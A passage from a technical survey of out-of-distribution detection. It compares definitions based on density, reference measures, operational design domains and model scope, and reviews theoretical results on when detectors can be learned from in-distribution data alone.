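A geometric definition errs in the other direction, labeling nearly every new image OOD. It would count an image as ID if it lies inside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that in high-dimensional spaces new data almost never fall inside the hull, even when they are ordinary test images.

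A looser definition counts x as OOD if its density p(x) is at most some threshold λ. Developers often choose λ so that 5% of inputs drawn from P have a density below it, which makes 5% of ID inputs OOD by definition. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish outliers from distribution shift, since an input from a low-density region may be an outlier even when the distribution hasn't changed.

Density also depends on how the inputs are represented. Many different regions hold 95% of P. If P is a bell curve, the excluded 5% could be the two tails or a thin strip in the middle. A density threshold excludes the tails, but density is probability per unit of volume, so a change of coordinates can change which region is excluded. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model of P, a continuous and invertible change of coordinates should not change which inputs are anomalies.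 For example, storing the logarithm of a photograph's brightness should not make the photograph an anomaly.

Density thresholds violate this principle. If an invertible map f re-encodes the inputs, the new density at f(x) is p(x) divided by the factor by which f stretches volume around x. In one dimension, replacing each x with the probability that P assigns to values below x makes the distribution uniform on [0, 1]. Every point then has density 1, so no threshold can separate inliers from outliers. A similar map exists in higher dimensions if P has a positive density on a convex region.

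Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 extends this to any ranking. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is a re-encoding under which the density at each x equals s(x). It replaces the last coordinate with the integral of p/s up to that point and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. This stretches volume around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by that factor gives s(x).

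Requiring every encoding to turn P into the same standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not avoid the problem. Their Proposition 2 shows that, in two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of any two chosen points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. The proof rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points, turning the inside by half a circle and leaving the edge fixed.

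Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people don't normally re-encode images to confuse a detector. But cameras and image processing impose encodings that nobody designed for anomaly detection, and ordinary pixel values can already give odd results. In their example of 15,625 random pixels, about one in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) A viewer would pick out the white dots as anomalies. But white and black have the same probability density, because black's larger share of the probability covers 1,000 times the volume. A density threshold can single out only the dark grey pixels, which a viewer would barely notice against black.

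Digital images partly avoid this problem, because there are finitely many of them and a one-to-one re-encoding does not change the probability of each one. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but note that such probabilities depend on how one divides up the possible inputs. Photos of plain walls and furry cats might be equally common, but fur can produce far more distinct image files, so each cat file would be less probable. Finer resolution would widen the difference.

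Zhang and colleagues were more hopeful about perfect models because they assumed that P gives some OOD images zero probability. Le Lan and Dinh assume that P has positive density everywhere. No sample can show which assumption is right.

### Weighting inputs by a reference measure

The classical formulation makes the choice of units explicit. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) measure the density h of P relative to a known reference distribution R over all inputs. Where h(x) = 5, P puts five times as much probability around x as R does. An input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, for some chosen threshold ρ. They stress that R and ρ jointly define the anomalies, and that many popular algorithms implicitly take R to be uniform.

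In exchange for choosing R, the developers get a miss rate that they can estimate. Steinwart and colleagues show that the following quantity is smallest when A is exactly the region where h exceeds ρ (apart from differences of probability zero):

[(1 − P(A)) + ρ · R(A)] / (1 + ρ).

The first term in the brackets is the false-alarm rate, which can be estimated from held-out ID data. R(A) is the miss rate under R, which can be estimated by drawing inputs from R and measuring the fraction the detector accepts. If R is uniform, R(A) is the volume of the accepted region. The result also justifies the common shortcut of training an ordinary classifier to tell the training data from artificial samples of R, as long as the developers weight the two kinds of error to match ρ.

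R(A) is a less demanding target than containment. It cannot be zero for a useful detector, because it also counts the cats and dogs that A should accept. Containment would require A to lie entirely within the region where h(x) > ρ, and nobody knows where that region is. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method that uses only test data from P to estimate, with guaranteed accuracy, how much A differs from this region, and they strongly believe that none can exist.

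The coordinate problem returns if the developers make R uniform only because they have no better idea. Suppose inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1. One detector accepts the interval [0.2, 0.4], which has a volume of 0.20, and a second accepts [0.7, 0.85], which has a volume of 0.15, so the second appears to miss less. If the developers record each input x as x² instead, the first detector's interval becomes [0.04, 0.16], with a volume of 0.12, and the second's becomes [0.49, 0.7225], with a volume of about 0.23. The first detector now appears to miss less, although neither has changed its decision on any input.

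The volume stays at 0.20 if the developers convert R along with the inputs, because the distribution that is uniform over x gives the x² interval [0.04, 0.16] a probability of √0.16 − √0.04 = 0.20. "Uniform over x" and "uniform over x²" are different assumptions about where OOD inputs come from.

A uniform distribution over pixel values is a poor assumption for images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a uniform draw looks like television static. Consider a detector that accepts every image whose values all lie in the darker half of the range. Its volume is 2^−3072, or about 10^−925, so its miss rate under R is almost zero. Yet it accepts a dim photograph of anything, so it would miss every dim aeroplane.

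The bound Q(A) ≤ M · R(A) from the first section does not help here. If Q produces only dim aeroplanes, all of its probability lies in A, so M must be at least 1/R(A), and the bound is at least 1.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend choosing the reference deliberately. They list several already tried, including P blurred with noise, the distribution implied by a file compressor, and a broader mixture that contains P. Re-encoding the inputs does not change the ratio of P's density to the reference's. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the reference is an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. A stated guess is easier to criticise than a hidden one, but a low miss rate is still little evidence that a detector will catch aeroplanes unless R produces something like them.

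### When nobody can say what P covers

Both definitions so far start from P, and for large language models it is unclear what P leaves out. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, note that training on broad, web-scale text has blurred the boundary between ID and OOD. For example, somebody has probably written online about even an obscure medieval tax, so a question about it may be ID even if it looks unusual.

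*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a toy model. The researchers planned to train a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so they could create OOD inputs by putting one typo in each of a chosen share of the words. The model processed text character by character so that a typo would not also change how the text was split into units. This works because they knew what the training text contained. The same typos would not be OOD for a model trained on much of the web, which will have encountered typos of every kind.

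The same paper treats jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety training, as a form of OOD input. But people publish such prompts online, and some may well be in the training data. We want to catch them because they cause harm, which has little to do with whether P could have produced them.

Shaheen and Mendelson let whoever deploys the model decide which inputs count as out of distribution. A company might restrict a model to banking questions and want a detector to turn away or reroute everything else. A question about car repair is then out of scope, even if the training text included a lot about cars. The detector still has to tell which questions are within the company's chosen scope. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 narrow types of request, their method did much worse with the smaller of two models. They suggest that the internal features the method relies on were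 too coarse to separate such specific requests.

### Outside the operational design domain

For vehicles and other machines, the corresponding document is the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Safety certification relies on it. Under this definition, O contains every input that arises outside those conditions, regardless of what the training data contained.

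Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a diagram of nested regions to show how the ODD relates to what a model has learned. W is everything the system could encounter in the world, C is the part of W that belongs to the ODD, and M is the part of C that the model covers. B marks gaps inside M.

The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign, which the model may not learn from the few training images of it, lies inside C but outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn because of the chosen training settings lies in B. All three are OOD relative to the model, but only the Chinese sign is OOD relative to the ODD. An OOD detector that enforced the ODD perfectly would therefore accept the other two, and the car might misread them.

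The difference is greatest for a car meant to drive anywhere. As Hodge and colleagues note, the ODD then covers the whole world, so C = W. That leaves O empty, so any detector meets the containment requirement, no matter how often the model fails.

The more carefully people write an ODD, the more inputs it clearly includes or excludes. "No snow" leaves it unclear whether a few flakes count, while a minimum visibility in metres is less ambiguous. A thermometer, a location record or a witness can often establish the conditions, so deciding whether an input falls within the ODD doesn't require a perfect image detector. This is a large advantage over using the support of P, which nobody can look up.

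But an ODD classifies conditions, while a detector receives only an image. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, give the example of a system meant only for Munich. A standard detector is unlikely to tell whether an image comes from Munich or another German city. Two plain stretches of road, one inside the domain and one outside, could even produce identical images. In that case the ODD does not define a set of images, and no function of the image could accept the first and flag the second.

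Cheng and colleagues recommend describing the domain through attributes such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. An image detector can use these attributes, but the domain they describe may differ from the intended one. If the domain is limited to Munich because a permit applies only there, a location sensor would enforce that limit better.

They also state what a detector should achieve, as requirements on A, the accepted region. A must lie inside both the operational domain that people have specified and the region where the network is certain of its prediction. The other two requirements are that an answer of "uncertain" counts as correct and that, when the network is certain, its error rate stays below a set limit. The developers can check the first two requirements separately, because neither depends on how the operational domain and the region of certainty overlap.

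Cheng and colleagues suggest judging whether a network is "certain" about an input by checking that it is correct about that input, then testing it on randomly altered copies within a small distance of the original. High reported confidence is not enough, since networks are sometimes overconfident. The test gives developers evidence about individual test images without requiring them to map the whole region of certainty.

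Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that proving either containment would be difficult. A proof that A contains no snow scene would need a definition of snow in terms of pixel values, which nobody has. Formal certificates usually cover sets that are easier to define, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose statistical tests. A manufacturer could first sell its cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners would use in all reasonable conditions. After collecting images for, say, a year, it could test the detector on those from outside the intended domain before offering autonomous driving inside that domain.

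One accepted snow scene in such a test would refute containment. As with the benchmark datasets, a test with no accepted snow scenes would bound the miss rate only for the conditions those cars encountered.

### Outside the model's scope

Since a system can fail inside its ODD, some researchers define O by the errors themselves. Guérin and colleagues write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) for the correct answer. The model scope is

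D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and O is everything outside it. A cartoon cat is in scope if the model labels it "cat", and an ordinary photograph of a cat is out of scope if the model labels it "dog". The aeroplane is always out of scope for the cat-dog classifier, because neither label is correct.

To show why they prefer this definition, Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the images had clearly changed, but the network still labelled four out of five correctly. Any brightness cutoff for calling the images OOD therefore seems arbitrary. One could instead call a whole set of images OOD when accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues consider this rule unambiguous, but it classifies sets, and a detector has to decide about one image at a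 time.

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) uses much the same definition to resolve the dispute about covariate shift. Most classifiers label some cartoon cats correctly and others incorrectly, so a detector should accept the ones its classifier gets right and reject the rest, rather than accept or reject them all.

In Averly and Chao's experiments with ImageNet classifiers, the best detector for new classes was not consistently the best for misclassified images of known classes. For those images, the classifier's highest class probability often worked better than more advanced scores. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) criticizes their framework for revealing the problems of existing methods without solving them. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a definition, whose purpose is to specify what methods should achieve.

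### What a perfect OOD detector would still accept

Guérin and colleagues measured how much the two targets differ. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD datasets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that flagged every OOD image and no ID image.

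When the OOD data were new classes, this perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors across 18 experiments. The errors it missed were all on ID images. When the OOD data were altered images or attacks, it caught an even smaller share of the errors and also discarded many correct answers.

The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a fraction α of inputs come from new classes and the network is wrong about a fraction e of the others. A perfect OOD detector then catches

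α / (α + (1 − α)e)

of all errors. Take e = 0.063, the error rate of the ResNet-34 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The detector catches 94% of errors if half the inputs are OOD, but only 14% if one in a hundred is. Where new classes are rare, most errors occur on ID inputs, and even perfect OOD detection would do little about them.

The choice of target also affects which real detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across the 54 scenarios. One, Outside-the-Box, flags an input when the network's internal features for it fall outside boxes fitted around the features of the training data. It clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images.

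The target also affects how developers should build a detector. Training images that the network misclassifies are in-distribution but outside the network's scope. When Guérin and colleagues excluded them while fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the average share of its flags that were justified stayed at 68%.

In the medical benchmark *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between how detectable a shift is and how much harm it does. They trained models to predict survival and recurrence from CT scans of head and neck cancer patients. For each of four scanner settings, such as exposure time, they trained on scans from one range of the setting and treated scans from another range as OOD. Combining the four settings with four medical outcomes gave 16 cases. They measured accuracy by the C-index, which is higher when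 patients with higher predicted risk tend to die or relapse sooner.

The drop in C-index varied widely. Longer exposure times lowered it from 0.891 to 0.593 for distant recurrence, while thicker image slices lowered it only from 0.658 to 0.657 for overall survival.

Zhao and colleagues then compared these drops with the performance of HazardDev, a detector they designed for survival models. It adds up the differences between a patient's predicted risk at each time point and the average for the training patients. Its detection performance correlated only weakly with the drops, with a Pearson correlation of 0.258 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.050. For overall survival, for example, it detected a change in pixel spacing with an AUROC of 0.604, although the C-index fell by only 0.049. For regional recurrence, thicker slices lowered the C-index by 0.163, but the AUROC was 0.523, close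 to chance.

This evidence is limited because it covers only 16 cases, and each ID or OOD test set contains 100 patients. HazardDev's AUROC also never exceeded 0.65, so a better detector might track harm more closely. But even the weak Pearson correlation comes from one case, the large drop for distant recurrence under longer exposure. Without it, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.08.

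### Objections to using the model's scope

This definition matches what engineers care about better than the others do, but it requires true labels. Developers can get these for test images by asking a person, so they can decide which images count as OOD without already having a perfect detector. Nobody has the true labels while the system is running, and if someone did, the model would be unnecessary.

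Some inputs have no clear label. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog should still count as a dog. They raise this as a problem for definitions based on the distribution, but it also affects their own, since the scope is only as clear as Ω(x). Survival prediction is harder. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of living five years and the patient dies after three, the prediction was not simply right or wrong. The C-index cannot determine whether that individual prediction was right, because it compares patients with one another.

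Retraining also changes the scope, whereas an ODD stays the same until somebody rewrites it. Two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different images, so an update can move some inputs into O and others out of it. Evidence that A lay inside the old scope does not show that it lies inside the new one, so the developers have to test again.

Another objection is that the scope counts lucky answers as safe. Suppose the cat-dog classifier has learned nothing useful about infrared photographs and is right about half of them by chance. That half is in scope, so a perfect detector would accept exactly those photographs. In an infrared video of one cat, one frame might be in scope and the next out of scope, even though the model can't recognize the cat in either. Cheng and colleagues' test on slightly altered copies would expose many of these lucky answers. It would not expose a model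 that labels every infrared picture "cat", because that model would still be right about altered pictures of cats without having learned to recognize them.

Finally, containment in the scope is very demanding because the model must never be wrong about an input the detector accepts. The ResNet-34 misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. If it has the same error rate on P, it is right about only 93.7% of P, so any detector that accepts 95% of P must accept some inputs outside the scope. Developers might settle for a low error rate among accepted inputs, a weaker guarantee that Cheng and colleagues think may suffice.

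The scope does not replace the ODD either. A model might read a Chinese traffic sign correctly even though nobody has assessed the car for Chinese roads. Alternatively, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts an input as OOD if the model cannot generalise to it or is not meant to. Under that definition, A would have to lie inside both the ODD and the scope.

The table compares the four definitions. No finite test can prove containment under any of them, but under the last two, a single accepted input is enough to disprove it.

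| Definition of O | Does it settle every input? | Can anyone decide membership without a perfect detector? | Could anyone check containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the support of P, or where its density is low | Yes, given P; the density version also needs a threshold and a choice of coordinates | No, because a sample does not reveal the support or the exact density | No; developers cannot even confirm that a particular accepted input is a miss |
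| Low density relative to a reference measure R | Yes, given P, R and a threshold | No, because the exact relative density is unknown | No, but they can estimate the accepted volume R(A) |
| Outside the ODD | Only as far as the description is precise, and identical images may come from inside and outside | Yes, if instruments or witnesses establish the conditions | One accepted input from outside refutes it; sampling bounds the miss rate for the source tested |
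| Outside the model's scope | Only where the task has a clear correct answer | Yes, for inputs that someone has labelled | One accepted error refutes it; sampling bounds the error rate for the source tested, until the next retraining |

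## What can be learned from in-distribution data alone

Even an exact definition of O would not tell developers how to train a detector that avoids it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any training procedure can succeed with only ID data. This work extends their 2022 conference paper.

They call a pair of distributions, P for ID inputs and Q for OOD inputs, a domain. The learner receives n examples from P. Its detector then faces a mixture in which a fraction α of the inputs come from Q. The ID risk is the average loss on inputs from P, and the OOD risk is the average loss on inputs from Q. If there is one ID class and every error costs 1, these are the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and their weighted sum is

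risk = (1 − α) · (1 − P(A)) + α · Q(A).

A detector with 5% false alarms and 20% misses has a risk of 0.065 when one input in ten is OOD. (With several ID classes, the ID risk also counts wrong labels.)

A domain space is the collection of domains that a theorem allows. A learning algorithm may be designed for a particular domain space, but it has no information about which domain it will face. OOD detection is learnable in a domain space if a single algorithm approaches the lowest risk available in its class of detectors, for every domain in the space, at a rate that depends only on n. Developers rarely know α, so Fang and colleagues mostly require this for every α at once.

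### Why some distributions have to be ruled out

The corresponding theory for ordinary classification allows any distribution, as long as training and test examples both come from it, so the error rate on the training sample estimates the future error rate. These estimates are accurate for all classifiers in a class at once if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide in every possible way. The learner can then pick the classifier with the fewest training errors.

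In OOD detection, the training sample can be used to estimate only the first term of the risk, the error on in-distribution inputs. If two domains have the same distribution P of in-distribution inputs but different distributions Q of OOD inputs, their training data follow the same distribution, so a learner can succeed on both only if one detector is close to optimal for both. Such a detector is not guaranteed to exist unless the domain space excludes some domains.

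OOD detection is not learnable when the space contains every domain, and a single photograph is enough to prove it. Suppose P and Q both produce that photograph every time. Accepting it gives a risk of α and flagging it gives 1 − α, so the right choice depends on α. But the training data are n copies of the photograph whatever α is. If the learner accepts it with probability q, its excess risk approaches 1 − q as α approaches 0, and q as α approaches 1. At least one of these limits is a half or more, however large n is.

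More generally, Fang and colleagues show that a single detector must be able to come close to both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate. This is impossible when P and Q overlap and the class contains some detectors with no false alarms and others with no misses. Any class that includes "accept everything" and "flag everything" contains both kinds.

This result is weaker than it may sound. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detection can be learnable for some overlapping distributions if α is known in advance. In the example, a learner given α = 0.1 would accept the photograph and have the best possible risk, which may still be poor.

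AUROC does not depend on α, but the difficulty remains. Suppose P produces one photograph of a tabby and one of a poodle, equally often. A score that ranks the tabby as more unusual has an AUROC of 0.75 if Q always produces the tabby, but 0.25 if Q always produces the poodle. You cannot tell from the training data which ranking to use. Fang and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for AUROC.

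Overlap also undermines the usual design, in which a detector screens inputs for a separate classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example with two equally common ID classes and an OOD source, all uniform on the same interval, where 40% of inputs are OOD (α = 0.4). Any input is more likely to be ID than OOD, so the best detector accepts everything. The classifier then has to guess between the two classes, and the system is wrong 70% of the time. Flagging everything would be wrong only 60% of the time. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, a learnable detector and a learnable classifier combine into a learnable system.

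### Separate distributions can still defeat a learner

If we allow only domains in which the supports of P and Q do not overlap, a perfect detector exists for each domain, but the learner's hypothesis class may not contain it.

Suppose inputs are numbers and each detector in the class accepts the numbers in one interval. The ID distribution P produces 1 and 3 equally often, and the OOD distribution Q always produces 2. An interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2, so every detector in the class must either miss every OOD input or flag at least half of the ID inputs. The better choice again depends on α.

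Fang and colleagues prove that this happens in any class with finite VC dimension, provided that for every input, some detector in the class can flag it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Networks with a fixed architecture and common activation functions have finite VC dimension. This property makes ordinary classification learnable, and it is also part of what makes OOD detection fail here.

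A richer set of detectors would solve the interval example. Their first positive result is that detection is learnable with a sufficiently large network if there are only finitely many possible inputs and the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. For one ID class, they show that the set has to contain practically every possible detector, assuming that it includes "accept everything" and, for any given input, a detector that flags it. A learner can then memorise its training data and accept nothing else. It never misses an OOD input, and its expected false-alarm rate is at most about 0.37 times the number of possible inputs divided by n, the number of training examples.

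The theorem applies to digital images because they satisfy the finiteness condition, but it doesn't help in practice. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a detector that accepts only its training photographs would flag nearly every new photograph of a cat.

A better learner would not avoid this without a stronger assumption. The argument behind Garov and Chaudhuri's "no free lunch" theorem shows that every learner given fewer examples than a third of the number of possible inputs has, on some domain, an expected risk of at least α or (1 − α)/2, whichever is smaller. For α = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.1, the same as the risk of having no detector at all.

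Fang and colleagues also consider domain spaces with finitely many possible ID distributions. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each ID distribution has a detector that is nearly the best both on that distribution and on every OOD source paired with it. The learner can then use its sample to identify the ID distribution and output the corresponding detector.

They motivate this case by saying that researchers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the theorem needs a finite list of candidate distributions in advance, together with the OOD sources that may accompany each. Infinitely many distributions could have produced even a single dataset, such as a developer's folder of cat and dog photographs.

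Their density condition is more informative. It assumes that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b everywhere in a space of known, finite volume. If the class also has finite complexity and contains a perfect detector for every domain, detection is learnable, with an excess risk that shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√n.

The role of the density limits is easiest to follow with one ID class. Among the detectors that accept every training example, let the learner choose the one whose accepted region A has the smallest volume. With enough examples, its false-alarm rate is at most some small ε. The perfect detector also accepts every training example, so A is no larger than the perfect region. The volume that A wrongly includes is therefore no more than the volume it wrongly leaves out. Since P has a density of at least 2/b on the perfect region, the volume left out is at most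 bε/2. Q's density is at most 2b, and so

Q(A) ≤ b²ε.

With b = 2 and ε = 0.01, the miss rate is at most 4%. With b = 10 and the same ε, the bound is 100%, which every miss rate satisfies.

This guarantee against misses requires no OOD examples, but it depends on density limits that apply to Q as well as P. The limits exclude the camera stuck facing an airline poster, because that camera concentrates all of Q on a few images. They also require Q to cover everything in the space that P does not, so a source that produces aeroplanes but no boats would break the assumption.

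### When the sample size may depend on P

Fang and colleagues require one learning rate for the whole domain space. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability: for a given accuracy and confidence, one sample size suffices for every domain. They also study non-uniform learnability, in which the learner may keep drawing examples for as long as it needs, provided that it eventually stops. (The paper prints the loss as 1 when the predicted and true labels agree. The definitions only make sense if the loss is 1 when they differ.)

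A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose P is uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to L except for one number m, and Q always produces m. A learner that accepts only the numbers it has seen in draws from P always flags m. If L is 100, then after 10,000 draws it has almost certainly seen every number P can produce. If L is a million, it has seen only about 1% of them and wrongly flags the rest. Since L can be arbitrarily large, no fixed sample size is enough for every domain.

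But the learner can test itself on fresh ID examples and continue until few of them are new to it. This works because false alarms can be measured from ID data, as the conformal calculation showed. The learner has to be designed from the start to rule out misses, because ID data can't be used to measure them.

Garov and Chaudhuri's main results are as follows. A Hölder density is one that cannot change too abruptly from one point to the next.

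| Assumption about P and Q | Learnable if the sample size may depend on P? | Learnable with one sample size for every P? |
|---|---|---|
| Their supports are disjoint | No | No |
| Their supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum diameter for P's support |
| Their supports are disjoint, and P or Q has a Hölder density with known constants | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum diameter for P's support |
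| Their supports are disjoint, and P's support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Their supports are disjoint, P's support is convex, and P has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if P's support has a bounded diameter |

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

The negative result in the first row of the table is stronger than the earlier one because it holds even if the learner can choose any detector and use any finite amount of data.

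To prove it, Garov and Chaudhuri start with P uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. With high probability, the learner stops after at most M draws. They then cut a tiny gap out of P, move the missing probability to the point 3, and let Q always produce a single point y inside the gap. If the gap is narrow enough, M draws from the original P will almost certainly all miss it, so the learner nearly always receives the same data as before and returns the same detector.

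Suppose the learner's expected risk is at most λ on every domain. Then it accepts any given y between 0 and 1 with probability at most about λ/α, because otherwise its misses alone would push the risk above λ in the domain where Q produces that y. On the original, gapless P, the detector therefore accepts at most a fraction λ/α of the ID inputs on average, so its false alarms contribute at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α) to the risk. This contribution is also at most λ, so λ ≥ α(1 − α).

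No learning rule can therefore have an expected risk below α(1 − α) on every domain with disjoint supports. With one OOD input in ten, this limit is 0.09, while a system that accepts everything has a risk of 0.10. The difference disappears if one also counts the false alarms in the domains with a gap and averages over the position of the gap. The limit then rises to the smaller of α, the risk of accepting everything, and 1 − α, the risk of flagging everything.

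The same construction refutes a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. They had proposed that OOD detection is learnable if the class of detectors has finite VC dimension and contains, for each domain, a detector that is nearly the best on both P and Q. Garov and Chaudhuri use a class in which each detector accepts the whole interval except for one point. No detector in the class can flag two points, so its VC dimension is 1. (As printed, the class leaves out the point 3, where some of the ID distributions have probability. The argument works if the detectors accept the interval and the point 3, again except for one point.)

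For every domain in the construction, this class contains a perfect detector, which flags only the point produced by Q. But the learner has to guess where that point lies in a continuous interval, with practically no information from the training data.

### Accepting only what no allowed source could produce

For the cases that are learnable, Garov and Chaudhuri propose what they call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It takes the training sample S and considers every domain in the space whose ID support contains S. It then accepts an input only if that input lies outside the OOD support in all of those domains:

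A = the intersection, over all domains with S inside the support of P, of the complement of the support of Q.

If the true domain is in the space, A contains no input that Q can produce, apart from a set of probability zero. The miss rate is therefore 0 from the first example onward. This is the containment guarantee from the first section, with O defined by the domain space. More data can only enlarge A, so the remaining question is whether A grows to cover nearly all of P.

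In-distribution data alone is not enough to build a useful detector if we assume only that the in-distribution P and the out-of-distribution Q have disjoint supports. Q could produce any point outside the training sample, so a detector that must never miss an out-of-distribution input can accept only the training points. When P is continuous, new in-distribution inputs almost never coincide with those points, so the detector flags practically everything.

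Suppose instead that the supports are more than τ apart. Then no OOD input can lie within τ of a training example, so the learner can accept a ball of radius τ around each one. For example, with τ = 0.10 and training points 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, the balls are the intervals [0, 0.20], [0.10, 0.30] and [0.25, 0.45], and the accepted region is their union, [0, 0.45]. If the assumption is true, this detector misses no OOD inputs, whatever Q is.

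If the true gap is only 0.06, P might cover the interval from 0.10 to 0.36, and Q might always produce 0.42. The detector accepts that point because it is 0.07 from the training example at 0.35, so the miss rate is 100%.

If the developers had set τ to 0.05, the detector would have accepted [0.05, 0.25] and [0.30, 0.40]. It would have flagged 0.42, but also ordinary ID inputs around 0.27. The larger, wrong value of τ therefore looks better on held-out ID data, because larger balls can only reduce false alarms. Tuning τ on such data would push a developer towards values that miss more OOD inputs.

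The amount of data needed is another problem. If P's support has a diameter of at most R in d dimensions, the proof covers it with M small cubes, where M is less than (2√d · R/τ)^d, and needs a sample point in every cube that holds a non-negligible share of P. About (M/ε) · ln(M/δ) examples are enough. (The paper prints ln(M/ε), but the proof's calculation requires δ there.) In one dimension with R = 1, τ = 0.10 and ε = δ = 0.05, M is at most 20 and the formula gives about 2,400 examples. For 32 × 32 colour images with the same ratio of R to τ, the upper bound on M is about 10^9353.

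Photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the number needed could be far smaller. Developers can check this directly by measuring the false-alarm rate, but they have no comparable way to check τ.

### Smooth densities and convex supports

The learner doesn't need a fixed gap if Q has a Hölder density, meaning one that changes by at most C · r^γ over a distance r, for known constants C and γ. Q's density is zero at each training example because the supports are disjoint, so it is low nearby. In one dimension with C = γ = 1, for example, the interval within 0.1 of a training example contains at most 1% of Q. The learner can therefore accept small regions around its training examples and keep the total miss rate low, though not zero.

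If P has the Hölder density instead, its density must be low near any OOD input. The learner divides the space into small cubes and accepts those that contain many training examples. Q may be arbitrarily concentrated, even on a single picture, and the smoothness condition applies only to P. But the result depends on disjoint supports, which confine Q to places where P's density is zero. If a picture of an aeroplane fell in a region where P's density is high, the detector would accept it.

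If P's support is convex, it contains every weighted average of the training examples, so the learner can safely accept their convex hull. For the numbers 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, the hull is the interval from 0.10 to 0.35. In one dimension, this method learns uniformly.

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a sample can miss almost all of the distribution P that the sample came from, however large the sample is. Suppose P spreads 99% of its probability evenly along the edge of a disc and puts 1% inside. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at the sampled points, so it covers at most 1% of P. Requiring P to have a density prevents this, because the edge then has probability zero. But P can still concentrate in an arbitrarily thin band near the edge, so no single sample size is enough for every P.

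The convex assumption is doubtful for photographs, since it makes the average of a cat picture and a dog picture in-distribution. New high-dimensional data also almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, as Guérin and colleagues noted, so a detector based on this assumption would flag nearly all ordinary inputs.

Each of these positive results assumes a limit on where OOD inputs can lie, such as a distance, a bound on density or a shape that Q must lie outside. ID data cannot confirm any of these limits. In the separation example, the training points 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 are equally compatible with an OOD source at 0.42 and one at 0.60.

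### The older theory of learning from positive examples

Learning from positive examples only is a much older problem with the same form. Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, remarked in the 1980s that one may want to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants without having to discuss that of non-elephants. In this setting, the learner receives only elephants, but its errors on both elephants and non-elephants count. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that OOD detection with one ID class can be viewed as this problem.

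Here the assumption is that the true "elephant region" belongs to a particular class of regions. Given a sample, the standard learner accepts the intersection of all regions in the class that contain the whole sample. This closely resembles Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure, and it too accepts no negatives if the assumption is true. The learner succeeds exactly when the class of all finite intersections of regions has finite VC dimension.

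Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides satisfy this condition because the intersection of two such rectangles is another one, and the learner draws the smallest rectangle around its data. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, and the learner ends up with the convex hull of its data. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, describe the general picture as largely negative, since almost no interesting classes are learnable from positive examples alone.

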